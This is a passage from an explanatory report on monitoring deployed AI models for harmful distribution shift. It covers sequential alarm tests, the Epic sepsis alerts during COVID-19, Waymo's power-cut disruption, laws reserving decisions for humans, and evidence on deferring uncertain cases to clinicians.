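The 390-case calculation assumes that the group looks at the result only once, at the end, but few managers would wait nine months to look. If the group tests five separate batches, it has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm even when the model is fine. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test designed to have a 10% false-alarm rate and recalculated it as new data arrived. The actual rate soon exceeded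 10%.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. A simple one for the hospital group starts with a score of 1. Each error doubles the score, because errors are twice as likely at a 4% rate as at 2%. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. As long as the true error rate is 2%, the score doesn't grow on average:

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$$

A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the group can check the score as often as it likes and raise the alarm at 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Five errors among the first 20 scans would trigger it. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the alarm takes about 400 scans on average, so this test is no faster than the fixed one. At a 10% error rate, it takes about 65 scans.

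In practice the group knows its original error rate only approximately, and the new rate may keep changing. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for both. It calculates an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment, which it updates with each new label. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the institution will tolerate. In one of their simulations, 1,000 earlier test cases put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was five points. The alarm therefore required strong evidence of a rise of about 7.5 points. An institution that wants to detect smaller changes needs a larger original test as well as more labels from current use.

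Because the method measures harm, it can ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in several ways and tested whether a network's error rate had risen by ten points. Moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently did harm, although to a person it looks like the mildest. A detector that reacted to visible change might have missed it and flagged less harmful distortions instead.

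Averaging over the whole period since deployment can greatly delay the detection of a rise in errors. Suppose the model makes 2% errors for its first year and 4% after that, and the limit is 3%. Even with perfect information, the average since deployment reaches 3% only after another full year. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any one of them does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each test and a new test every week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks, which many hospitals would find too short. With a 1% rate it is at least 100 weeks, but real increases in error take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method of this kind, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases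 in error.

Late labels delay the alarm but do not invalidate these tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get more from each label by using a second model to predict the missing ones. Suppose the second model's predictions imply that the deployed model has an error rate of 3% on 2,000 unlabelled scans. On 100 labelled scans, the predictions imply 4%, but the true error rate is 5%. The method adds the one-point difference to the 3% and estimates 4% overall. If the second model is poor, the estimate is still right on average but less precise.

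Zhang and colleagues report that their method raises alarms earlier than true labels alone. The labelled scans have to be a random sample from the same period, because a hospital that followed up only the cases doctors complained about would distort the correction.

### Has the current decision stopped being the best one?

It can be right to keep using a model after its error rate rises. Suppose the rate goes from 2% to 4% because images from the new scanner are harder to read, and the doctors now misread 5% of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would correctly detect that the model's error rate has passed the limit, but handing the scans to the doctors would lead to more errors.

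Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, test for this directly. They estimate how much worse the current decision $z_0$ is than the best available one under present conditions:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of } z_0] - \min_z \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of } z]$$

The alarm goes off when $\Delta$ is convincingly above a tolerance. In the example it would stay off, because the model is still the better option. It could also go off when the model's error rate has not changed. If the model still made errors on 2% of scans but the doctors' error rate had fallen to 1%, keeping the model would cause one extra error per 100 scans.

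The method is for planning problems such as dividing staff between districts. It first infers what the planners must have cared about for the original decision to make sense. Then it finds the best decision for half of the new data and compares it with the current one on the other half. Using the same half for both steps would make the new decision look better than it is.

In one experiment, a simulated shop divided its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories. When the pictured products changed but demand for each group did not, a standard test for distribution shift raised an alarm in all 50 runs, and the new method did so in 6% of them. When a different shift made the shelf plan wrong, the new method raised an alarm in 68% of runs, and a test of the plan's cost did so in only 4%. The researchers designed that shift to barely affect the cost, so the 4% figure shows that a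 cost test can miss a wrong plan, but not that it often does.

They also applied the method to Atlanta's police zones, which the city drew in 2011 and replaced in March 2019. A standard change detector was above its alarm level at every check. The new method first raised an alarm in June 2016, almost three years before the city acted. The replacement plan reduced the imbalance in workload by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan existed by 2019. Whether June 2016 was the right date is harder to know, because that depends on the researchers' model of the planners' goals and their choice of tolerance. Zheng and colleagues also leave correcting for repeated checks to future work, so a hospital that uses the method weekly should not assume that the stated false-alarm rate still holds.

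### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Epic Systems sells a sepsis model that gives each patient a score, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a score of 6 set off an alert, at most once a day per patient. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 9–10% of patients set off an alert each day. The share was 11% in the week after the first case, then 15%, 21% and 23% in the next three weeks. The hospitals had far fewer patients by then, but the total number of alerts still rose by 43% in the fourth week.

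The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. The study attributes the pause to nurses' complaints about too many alerts and mentions no numerical stop level. A warning level of 12% and a stop level of 20%, applied to the average of the 24 hospitals, would have produced a warning in the third week and a stop in the fourth. The nurses' complaints led to a pause about as quickly as a formal rule would have. A rule would mainly have given the hospital an extra week to prepare, and would also have worked on a ward where staff had learned to ignore the alerts.

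The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and their number is weak evidence either way, because accurate alerts can overwhelm nurses too.

Michigan had more serious evidence against the model from before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's ranking score was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, it would flag about 19 of every 100 stays, including two or three with sepsis, and miss almost five other stays with sepsis.

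Counting alerts could not have revealed this, because a model that has always performed poorly can have a steady alert rate. People who monitor only for change are assuming that the model's performance was acceptable at the start, and somebody has to establish that with local outcomes.

Epic disputed the criticism, arguing in a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses better. That is true, but the model was already missing 67% of cases, and a higher threshold would make it miss more. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers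 too imprecise to be clinically useful.

Epic later changed the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the original used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while version 2, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Its ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, but it still produced many alerts, most of them false, and results varied widely between institutions. Local training accounts for differences between hospitals at the time of training, but it doesn't protect against the next pandemic unless someone retrains the model.

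### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go ahead. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a burst and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

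Waiting for confirmation is a cautious and sensible rule for a single car, but it fails when every car needs help at once. In an invented example, 20 remote workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute, and they normally receive ten a minute. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a car joining it will wait 15 minutes in the middle of a junction. A company could predict this with simple arithmetic, but only if it tested the fallback for a whole fleet as well as for one car.

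Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by revising its emergency procedures. The cars will therefore cross without help more often in the conditions that had previously triggered requests for it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can do this. If none of them caused a collision, the formula for failure-free tests puts the collision rate below about one in 2,300 crossings. That bound is optimistic because crossings in one city on one day are far from independent, and even a rate of one in 2,300 would be too high.

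The sepsis alerts and the taxis failed in a similar way. The shift gave the people who were supposed to handle difficult cases more work than they had time for. An institution that sets an error level at which it will stop the system should probably also set a limit on the number of cases waiting for these people.

### Choosing a response

A complete stop is the quickest response and requires no understanding of the cause. It is safe when the task can be delayed, as when a clinic postpones a routine eye test. But a taxi that stops in a junction with moving traffic replaces one danger with another, so a vehicle needs somewhere safe to stop as well as a rule for when to stop.

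Going back to an older method keeps the service running, but the same shift may affect the older method too. Before hospitals had sepsis models, they used simple rules based on signs such as temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. COVID-19 also changes those signs, so a hospital that returned to the old rules in April 2020 could have continued to get too many alerts. Older methods also become less reliable when staff get out of practice using them.

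Moving the threshold takes minutes and is suitable when a shift has raised or lowered all the scores together. In the pandemic, a higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts. But if the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, as Michigan's committee concluded, the remaining alerts might still have flagged the wrong patients.

Recalibration is a more careful way to correct the stated risks, but it requires confirmed outcomes. With 25 confirmed cases of sepsis, the corrected odds could still be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With 100 cases the factor is about 1.2, but finding that many takes about 1,400 patients at a sepsis rate of 7%. A large hospital could see that many patients in weeks. If an outcome takes months to confirm, the shift may have passed before the system can be recalibrated.

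Updating the model takes longest, and the manufacturer of an authorised medical device may also need permission. In the United States, a manufacturer can get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan must describe the specific changes planned, the data and tests for each one, the results an update must achieve before release, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

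Suppose the developer of the eye-screening model expects camera makers to change their sensors. In its plan, the developer could commit to retraining the model on at least 2,000 photographs from any new sensor, and to releasing the update only if the retrained model finds at least 85% of diseased patients and correctly clears at least 85% of healthy ones in a separate test. When the dark specks appear, the developer can start retraining at once instead of first negotiating the terms with the regulator.

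Under such a plan, the updated device must keep its intended use, so a plan for new sensors can't be used to extend screening to children. An update that fails the agreed tests can't be released under the plan. The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer described in advance, and the most dangerous shift may be one that nobody thought of. In January 2020, for example, few developers of sepsis models would have included a plan for a new respiratory virus.

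The plan doesn't speed up evidence collection either. A breast-screening developer would still need the 150–200 cancers that Kelly and colleagues recommend for measuring sensitivity in a subgroup. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital can't use it to justify its own modifications. The hospital's quickest remedy is still to stop using the product, which it can do without anyone's permission.

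### How readily should an institution stop?

Stopping a good model does harm too. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model has really become worse than the fallback. If it has, suspending it prevents $G$ errors per 100 cases. If it hasn't, suspending it adds $H$ errors. Suspension is the better choice if

$$\pi G > (1-\pi)H \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

Suppose the fallback is wrong 3% of the time and the model is wrong 2% of the time when it works properly, so $H = 1$. If the suspected shift would raise the model's error rate to 8%, then $G = 5$ and the institution should suspend the model once $\pi$ passes 17%. If the shift would raise it only to 4%, then $G = 1$ and the institution should wait until a real decline is more likely than not.

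$\pi$ depends on how often declines happen as well as on the alarm. With a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, an alarm implies a 64% chance of a real decline if declines happen in 10% of monitoring periods. If they happen in only 2% of periods, the chance is about 25%. The second institution should still suspend the model over a suspected jump to 8%, but not over a suspected rise to 4%.

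Nobody has good figures for how often clinical models decline. Yousef and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, drawn from several fields, got worse over time, but they warn against applying that figure to pathology. All four of Kopanitsa's systems got worse, but Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been through frequent retraining or threshold changes, so the result applies to models that people leave alone. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 relevant studies. Few followed a model in live use, and those that did came mostly from radiology and from rich countries. The review left out preprints and regulators' databases, so manufacturers and authorities may know more than has appeared in journals.

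A model can also appear to decline because it is working. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and she never needs intensive care, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Kopanitsa's deterioration model came to overstate risk after deployment, and successful treatment could explain part of that. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023) describes a simulation in which using models to predict kidney injury and death in intensive care could impair both their own later performance and that of other models. A hospital could distinguish a real decline from the effect of successful treatment by hiding the score for a random group of patients, but that would withhold a warning that might help them.

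The harm from stopping sepsis alerts is equally uncertain. The 2021 study of the 24 hospitals notes that nobody had shown that such systems reliably improve outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a later meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found that patients were 19% less likely to die where an emergency department had introduced a sepsis alert system (95% interval 9% to 29%).

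## Which tasks are reserved for people, and on what grounds?

A hospital that suspends its sepsis model can switch it back on once the model works again. Other restrictions last longer. Legislators and governments have kept models from making certain decisions alone, including some decisions to fire an employee or refuse a loan. They give three grounds for this, often in the same debate.

There are three main grounds for reserving a task for people. The first is reliability, when the model makes too many harmful mistakes. The second is answerability, the idea that somebody must explain a decision, listen to objections and face the consequences if it was wrong. A court can't fine a model or make it apologise. The third is principle, the view that a person should make the decision however accurate the machine is. Many people would say this about sentencing someone to prison.

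Of these grounds, only concern about reliability would disappear if a model never made a mistake. In practice, it disappears only for the kinds of input on which somebody has shown that the model works, so a new scanner can bring it back.

The earlier test for excluding unfamiliar cases compared the model's error rate $e_m$ with the fallback's, $e_f$, given the harm $L$ from an error and the extra cost $c$ of the fallback. If having a person decide is worth $v$ in itself, reserving the task is worthwhile when

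$$(e_m - e_f)\,L + v > c$$

For a perfect model, $e_m$ is 0 and the condition becomes $v > c + e_f L$. With the earlier figures (a person who is wrong 5% of the time, £1,000 of harm per error and £30 per case), $v$ would have to exceed £80. Someone who reserves a decision for people on principle may refuse to put a price on it, but still accepts five avoidable errors per 100 cases.

Someone can be answerable for an AI system's decisions even if no person decides each case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and largely protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. Having a person sign off on every case gives people someone to blame, but if that person lacked the time or information to catch an error, blaming them is unfair and does little to prevent the next one.

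### Loans and faces in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still "obtain human intervention", give their point of view and contest the result. A bank may therefore be able to refuse a loan automatically, as long as a person will reconsider the refusal if the applicant asks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would make the contract exception easier to use.

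EU law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal. European data protection authorities have said that the review must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, enough to notice a missing payslip but hardly to reconsider the risk. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The right applies however accurate the model is, so it seems to rest mainly on answerability and principle.

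Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They don't have to decide every case. A teacher overseeing an exam-scoring system could let thousands of marks through unsigned and step in over a few. Signing every mark would not be enough by itself to meet the requirement. Oversight must also be "commensurate" with the risk, which lets the provider of a safer system justify lighter oversight.

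Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watch list. An organisation can't act on a match unless at least two people with suitable training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These areas include many of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

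Suppose a camera scans 10,000 passers-by and wrongly matches one in 1,000, producing ten false matches. If a checker mistakenly confirms 20% of these, two get through. With two checkers who err independently, an average of 0.4 get through. But if the second checker sees the first one's answer and repeats 80% of the mistakes, 1.6 get through. Having both checkers sign the same form would therefore defeat the purpose of a second check, although under the Act's preamble an automatic log can serve as a record of the separate checks.

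The preamble justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match, which is a reliability ground. If the system wrongly matched only one face in a million, the second checker would have almost no errors to catch, but the second check would still be required until legislators changed the rule.

### Firing someone in California

California's new law on automated employment decisions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), was completed on 30 September 2026 and applies from July 2027. An employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person "corroborate the decision". If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive a notice saying that a human reviewed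 the decision. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

A signature alone would not meet the duty to corroborate, but a poor check might, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse's new scanners miss one parcel in five, so a worker who handled 500 parcels gets credit for 400 and falls below a target of 450. A manager who opens the scan log will see 400 and confirm the dismissal. Asking a colleague or counting the parcels would reveal the mistake, but the law doesn't require the manager to do either. Unlike the AI Act, it also doesn't require the reviewer to be trained.

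The law's supporters relied on different grounds. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said that AI must remain a tool under human control, and a union leader appealed to the "dignity of work". Both are arguments from principle, whereas the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026), describes relying on these systems without proper oversight as potentially hazardous.

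The text has no exemption for accurate systems, so reliability can't be its only basis. But it lets unions and employers waive the rules in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management, which suggests it doesn't treat a human decision as something every worker is owed regardless of any agreement. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected to notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

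### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire before using a system. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on how seriously its decisions could affect people's rights, health or finances, or the environment, and on how reversible the effects would be. At levels I and II, the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV, "the final decision must be made by a human". A person who only signs off on the system's output has not made the decision in any ordinary sense, though an auditor might struggle to prove that signing was all they did.

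A very accurate system can still be at level IV, so whether a person must make the decision doesn't depend directly on accuracy. But the questionnaire gives credit for safeguards such as testing data for bias, and strong safeguards can lower a score by 15%. A hypothetical visa system that scored 55% would drop to about 47%, below the 50% line between levels II and III. The department could then let the system decide alone.

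When a model may meet unfamiliar cases, reversibility is a sensible test of which decisions to reserve for people. An official can issue a wrongly refused fishing permit the next week, but can't easily undo a deportation. The EU's scientific and ethics advisers use a similar test in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calling for stronger human oversight where a deployment would be hard to reverse.

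### Judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. The latest version reported by the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates from January 2023, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text. US Senator Gallego (2026) had written to the department with concerns that a rushed update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

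The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A signed order could apparently satisfy the directive if the commander used real judgment in choosing the place, time and kind of target, even if the weapon then picked individual targets itself.

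Someone who worked on the directive's 2023 revision writes in War on the Rocks that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for the tactical use of force, and the wording supports that account. Officials have described the rule as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The official also says that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This argument concerns who is answerable for the system's use, and it is compatible with giving machines a much larger role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.

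A proposal approved by a Senate panel would define human judgment more concretely. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets. These requirements would make mistakes easier to investigate, but a person could supervise a weapon without approving each shot.

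None of these rules names an accuracy at which the requirement ends, though some leave room to relax it.

| Rule | What the person must do | Would a signature suffice? | Can it relax as models improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decide, or reconsider an automated decision on request | No | No |
| AI Act Article 14, in general | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | No | Yes, if the risk falls |
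| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people verify each match separately | No | Only if the law changes or waives the check |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate a decision that relies primarily on the system | No | No |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Make the final decision | No | Only if the system's impact score falls |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment | Possibly, on a carefully considered order | Yes, because "appropriate" depends on context |

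Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that software can't replace human judgment in close ground combat. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised his platoon to shoot. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

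His story better supports reserving tasks for people on grounds of accountability than on grounds of accuracy. He accepts that software might have flagged contradictions in what he was told, but he believes more data and computing power won't give machines judgment. That prediction about reliability could prove wrong, but his willingness to answer for the mistake would still matter.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

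The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, but would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gives a different ground for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He says that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would need oversight that doesn't yet exist. He accepts that these weapons may prove critical to national defence and says that Anthropic offered to help make the models more reliable. He objects to mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". Better models would weaken his objection to the weapons but not to the surveillance, which they would make more effective.

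Amodei says the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". This position is about who decides, so the department could agree with all of Anthropic's error figures and still hold that the law and the chain of command should set the limits, not a supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agrees that operational decisions belong to the military, but describes his two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. He also reports that the department had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company would challenge the designation in court.

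The department wants the kind of freedom American doctors have to use a device outside its indications, while Anthropic acts more like a manufacturer whose software rejects the wrong camera. A supplier usually knows more about how its model fails, which is a good reason to take its warning seriously. But the military knows more about the alternatives, so the supplier's knowledge is a weaker reason to let it make the final decision.

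The June 2026 presidential memorandum strengthened the department's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum holds commanders at every level personally accountable and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy.

Neither side objects to autonomous weapons on principle, though the Red Cross comes closer to doing so. In Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Hinds describes a "fundamental ethical concern" about an algorithm determining life-and-death decisions. A more accurate weapon would not remove that concern.

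### When more data can't settle the answer

An error rate can be measured only when there is a correct answer. A tumour is either present or absent, but some legal and administrative questions have no correct answer until somebody chooses between competing values. In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott distinguishes technical uncertainty, such as noisy or missing data, from social uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity, conflicting norms and official discretion. Better data can reduce technical uncertainty, but Elliott argues that some social uncertainty is desirable because vague laws leave room for norms to change.

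In an invented example, a family in a damp flat asks to move up the queue for public housing. Of 100 housing officers, 60 would agree because the children are ill, and 40 would refuse because other families have waited longer. With more records, a model could estimate the 60% more precisely, but it could not learn from them how to weigh illness against waiting time. If the agency trains the model to predict the most common decision, the model will grant every such request, and the view of the 40 officers will no longer affect the outcome, even though nobody has argued against it.

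Elliott also discusses *Snell v. United Specialty*, a 2024 insurance case in which an American judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping. ChatGPT's answer did not affect the outcome. More examples of everyday speech could show how people use the word "landscaping", but not whether the insurer or the customer should bear the cost of an unclear policy.

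In Elliott's preliminary tests, GPT-4 tended to apply the surface wording of rules and sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. These results are weak evidence about current models. Judges also disagree about how closely to follow a text, so calling a literal reading a defect takes a side in that dispute. The argument from competing values doesn't depend on this evidence, because it would apply equally to a model that reasoned like an excellent judge.

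### What people lose when a task is reserved

The 40 families who were refused had the same illness and the same damp as the other 60, and lost because of who opened their file. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. A gap that large is hard to defend as healthy disagreement about values. A model that weighted illness and waiting the same way in every case would at least treat similar families alike, and if the agency published the weights, voters could object to them.

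Reserving a task for people can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a year, mostly on plain facts such as income. If its officers are wrong on 7% and a model would be wrong on 4%, leaving the decisions to officers causes 300 more errors a year, and claimants wrongly refused money for rent may not care much that a person made the decision.

This objection is strong when the facts settle the answer. When values compete, consistency is worth less, because the model may keep applying a choice that nobody would now defend. If the public comes to think that children's health should count for more, the right answer changes even though the applications look the same, which is a concept shift.

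An agency could ask elected officials to set the weights for conflicts they can foresee, and reserve the rest for its officers. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims raise a conflict that no published weight covers. If the officers are three percentage points less accurate than the model on these claims too, insofar as the claims have right answers, reserving them adds about 15 errors a year, compared with 300 if officers decided all 10,000.

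## Does handing uncertain cases to people reduce error?

The benefits agency that reserves 500 claims for its officers accepts about 15 extra errors so that people can settle conflicts between values. Most institutions that pass cases to people, however, hope to reduce errors. They succeed only if reviewers are good at the cases the model passes on, which are seldom typical.

### The condition for useful deferral

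Suppose a model defers a share $d$ of its cases. It would have been right on a share $m_D$ of those, and the reviewers are right on a share $h_D$. The model handles the other cases as before, so deferral changes overall accuracy by

$$\Delta = d\,(h_D - m_D)$$

Yu and colleagues proved that handing uncertain cases to reviewers reduces error only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on those cases. The formula doesn't include the reviewers' accuracy on all cases.

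Handing uncertain cases to a person reduces error only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of 1,000 cases and defers the 100 it finds most uncertain, of which it would have got 70 right. The reviewer is right on 90% of all cases but only 65% of the deferred ones, so overall accuracy falls to 94.5%. A manager who assumed the reviewer's 90% applied to the deferred cases would have expected 97%. Another reviewer, right on only 85% of all cases but 80% of the deferred ones, would raise accuracy to 96%.

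The break-even accuracy can be high, as in the river study, where reviewers had to be right 93.05% of the time. Comparing average harm instead of accuracy also requires using the deferred cases.

### Learning where clinicians do better

CoDoC, a system built mainly by researchers at Google and DeepMind, applies this condition separately at each level of a model's confidence. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with a fixed diagnostic model. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score $z$, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis.

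Let $a(z)$ be 1 if the model would flag a patient with score $z$ and 0 if it would clear her. Let $s(z)$ be the share of sick patients with that score whom clinicians flag, and $c(z)$ the share of healthy ones whom they clear. With a weight $\lambda$ on finding disease, the advantage of deferring is

$$A(z) = \lambda\,p(z|\text{sick})\,[s(z) - a(z)] + (1-\lambda)\,p(z|\text{healthy})\,[c(z) - (1 - a(z))]$$

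and CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is positive. Suppose 4% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones fall in a range of scores that the model flags. If clinicians would catch 90% of those sick patients and clear 80% of the healthy ones, deferring the whole range costs 0.4 percentage points of sensitivity and gains 0.8 points of specificity. With equal weights, it is worth deferring.

The past cases usually include few cancers, so many deferral ranges fit them equally well. CoDoC chooses one by smoothing the estimated score distributions. With plenty of data, this performed almost the same as a simple search for thresholds, but it worked better when data were scarce.

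Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The usual two readers with arbitration had found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. When CoDoC selected which women to send to those readers, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The model alone found 64.9% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.9% of the other women.

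A second setting looks less attractive. It found 71.0% of cancers, about 14 more cases than the readers did, but correctly cleared only 95.1% of women without cancer, which means roughly 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count this specificity as non-inferior because they allowed a margin of five points. Double reading had a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, so the margin would allow more than twice as many false alarms.

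The tuberculosis results show that deferral can't help when an AI system is much better than the clinicians and its confidence scores don't identify a group of patients for whom the clinicians do better. The researchers applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that choose which patients in Bangladesh need a laboratory test after a chest X-ray. Deferring some patients to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems, but gave no significant improvement for the two most accurate. Results for those two barely improved even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by choosing its deferral ranges on the test data itself. Both systems were much better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not identify such a group.

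CoDoC also improved results when the team applied a mammography model to an American population it had not trained on, where the model's own accuracy had dropped. Compared with the local radiologists, the combination either found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers or correctly cleared 3.2 percentage points more of the other women, with fewer than half the readings. But the team had first fitted the deferral rule to 8,783 local examinations with known outcomes, 139 of them cancers. This approach suits a hospital planning to use a model on a new population, but is less useful to one whose scanner has just changed. The American radiologists could also see three-dimensional images that the model didn't receive, which may partly explain why their opinions helped.

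All of these results come from simulations using past records, in which clinicians read the images without the model. They don't show how a radiologist behaves when she knows a model has analyzed the image and referred it to her.

### Experiments with people and models together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of this research, pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. These differences are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

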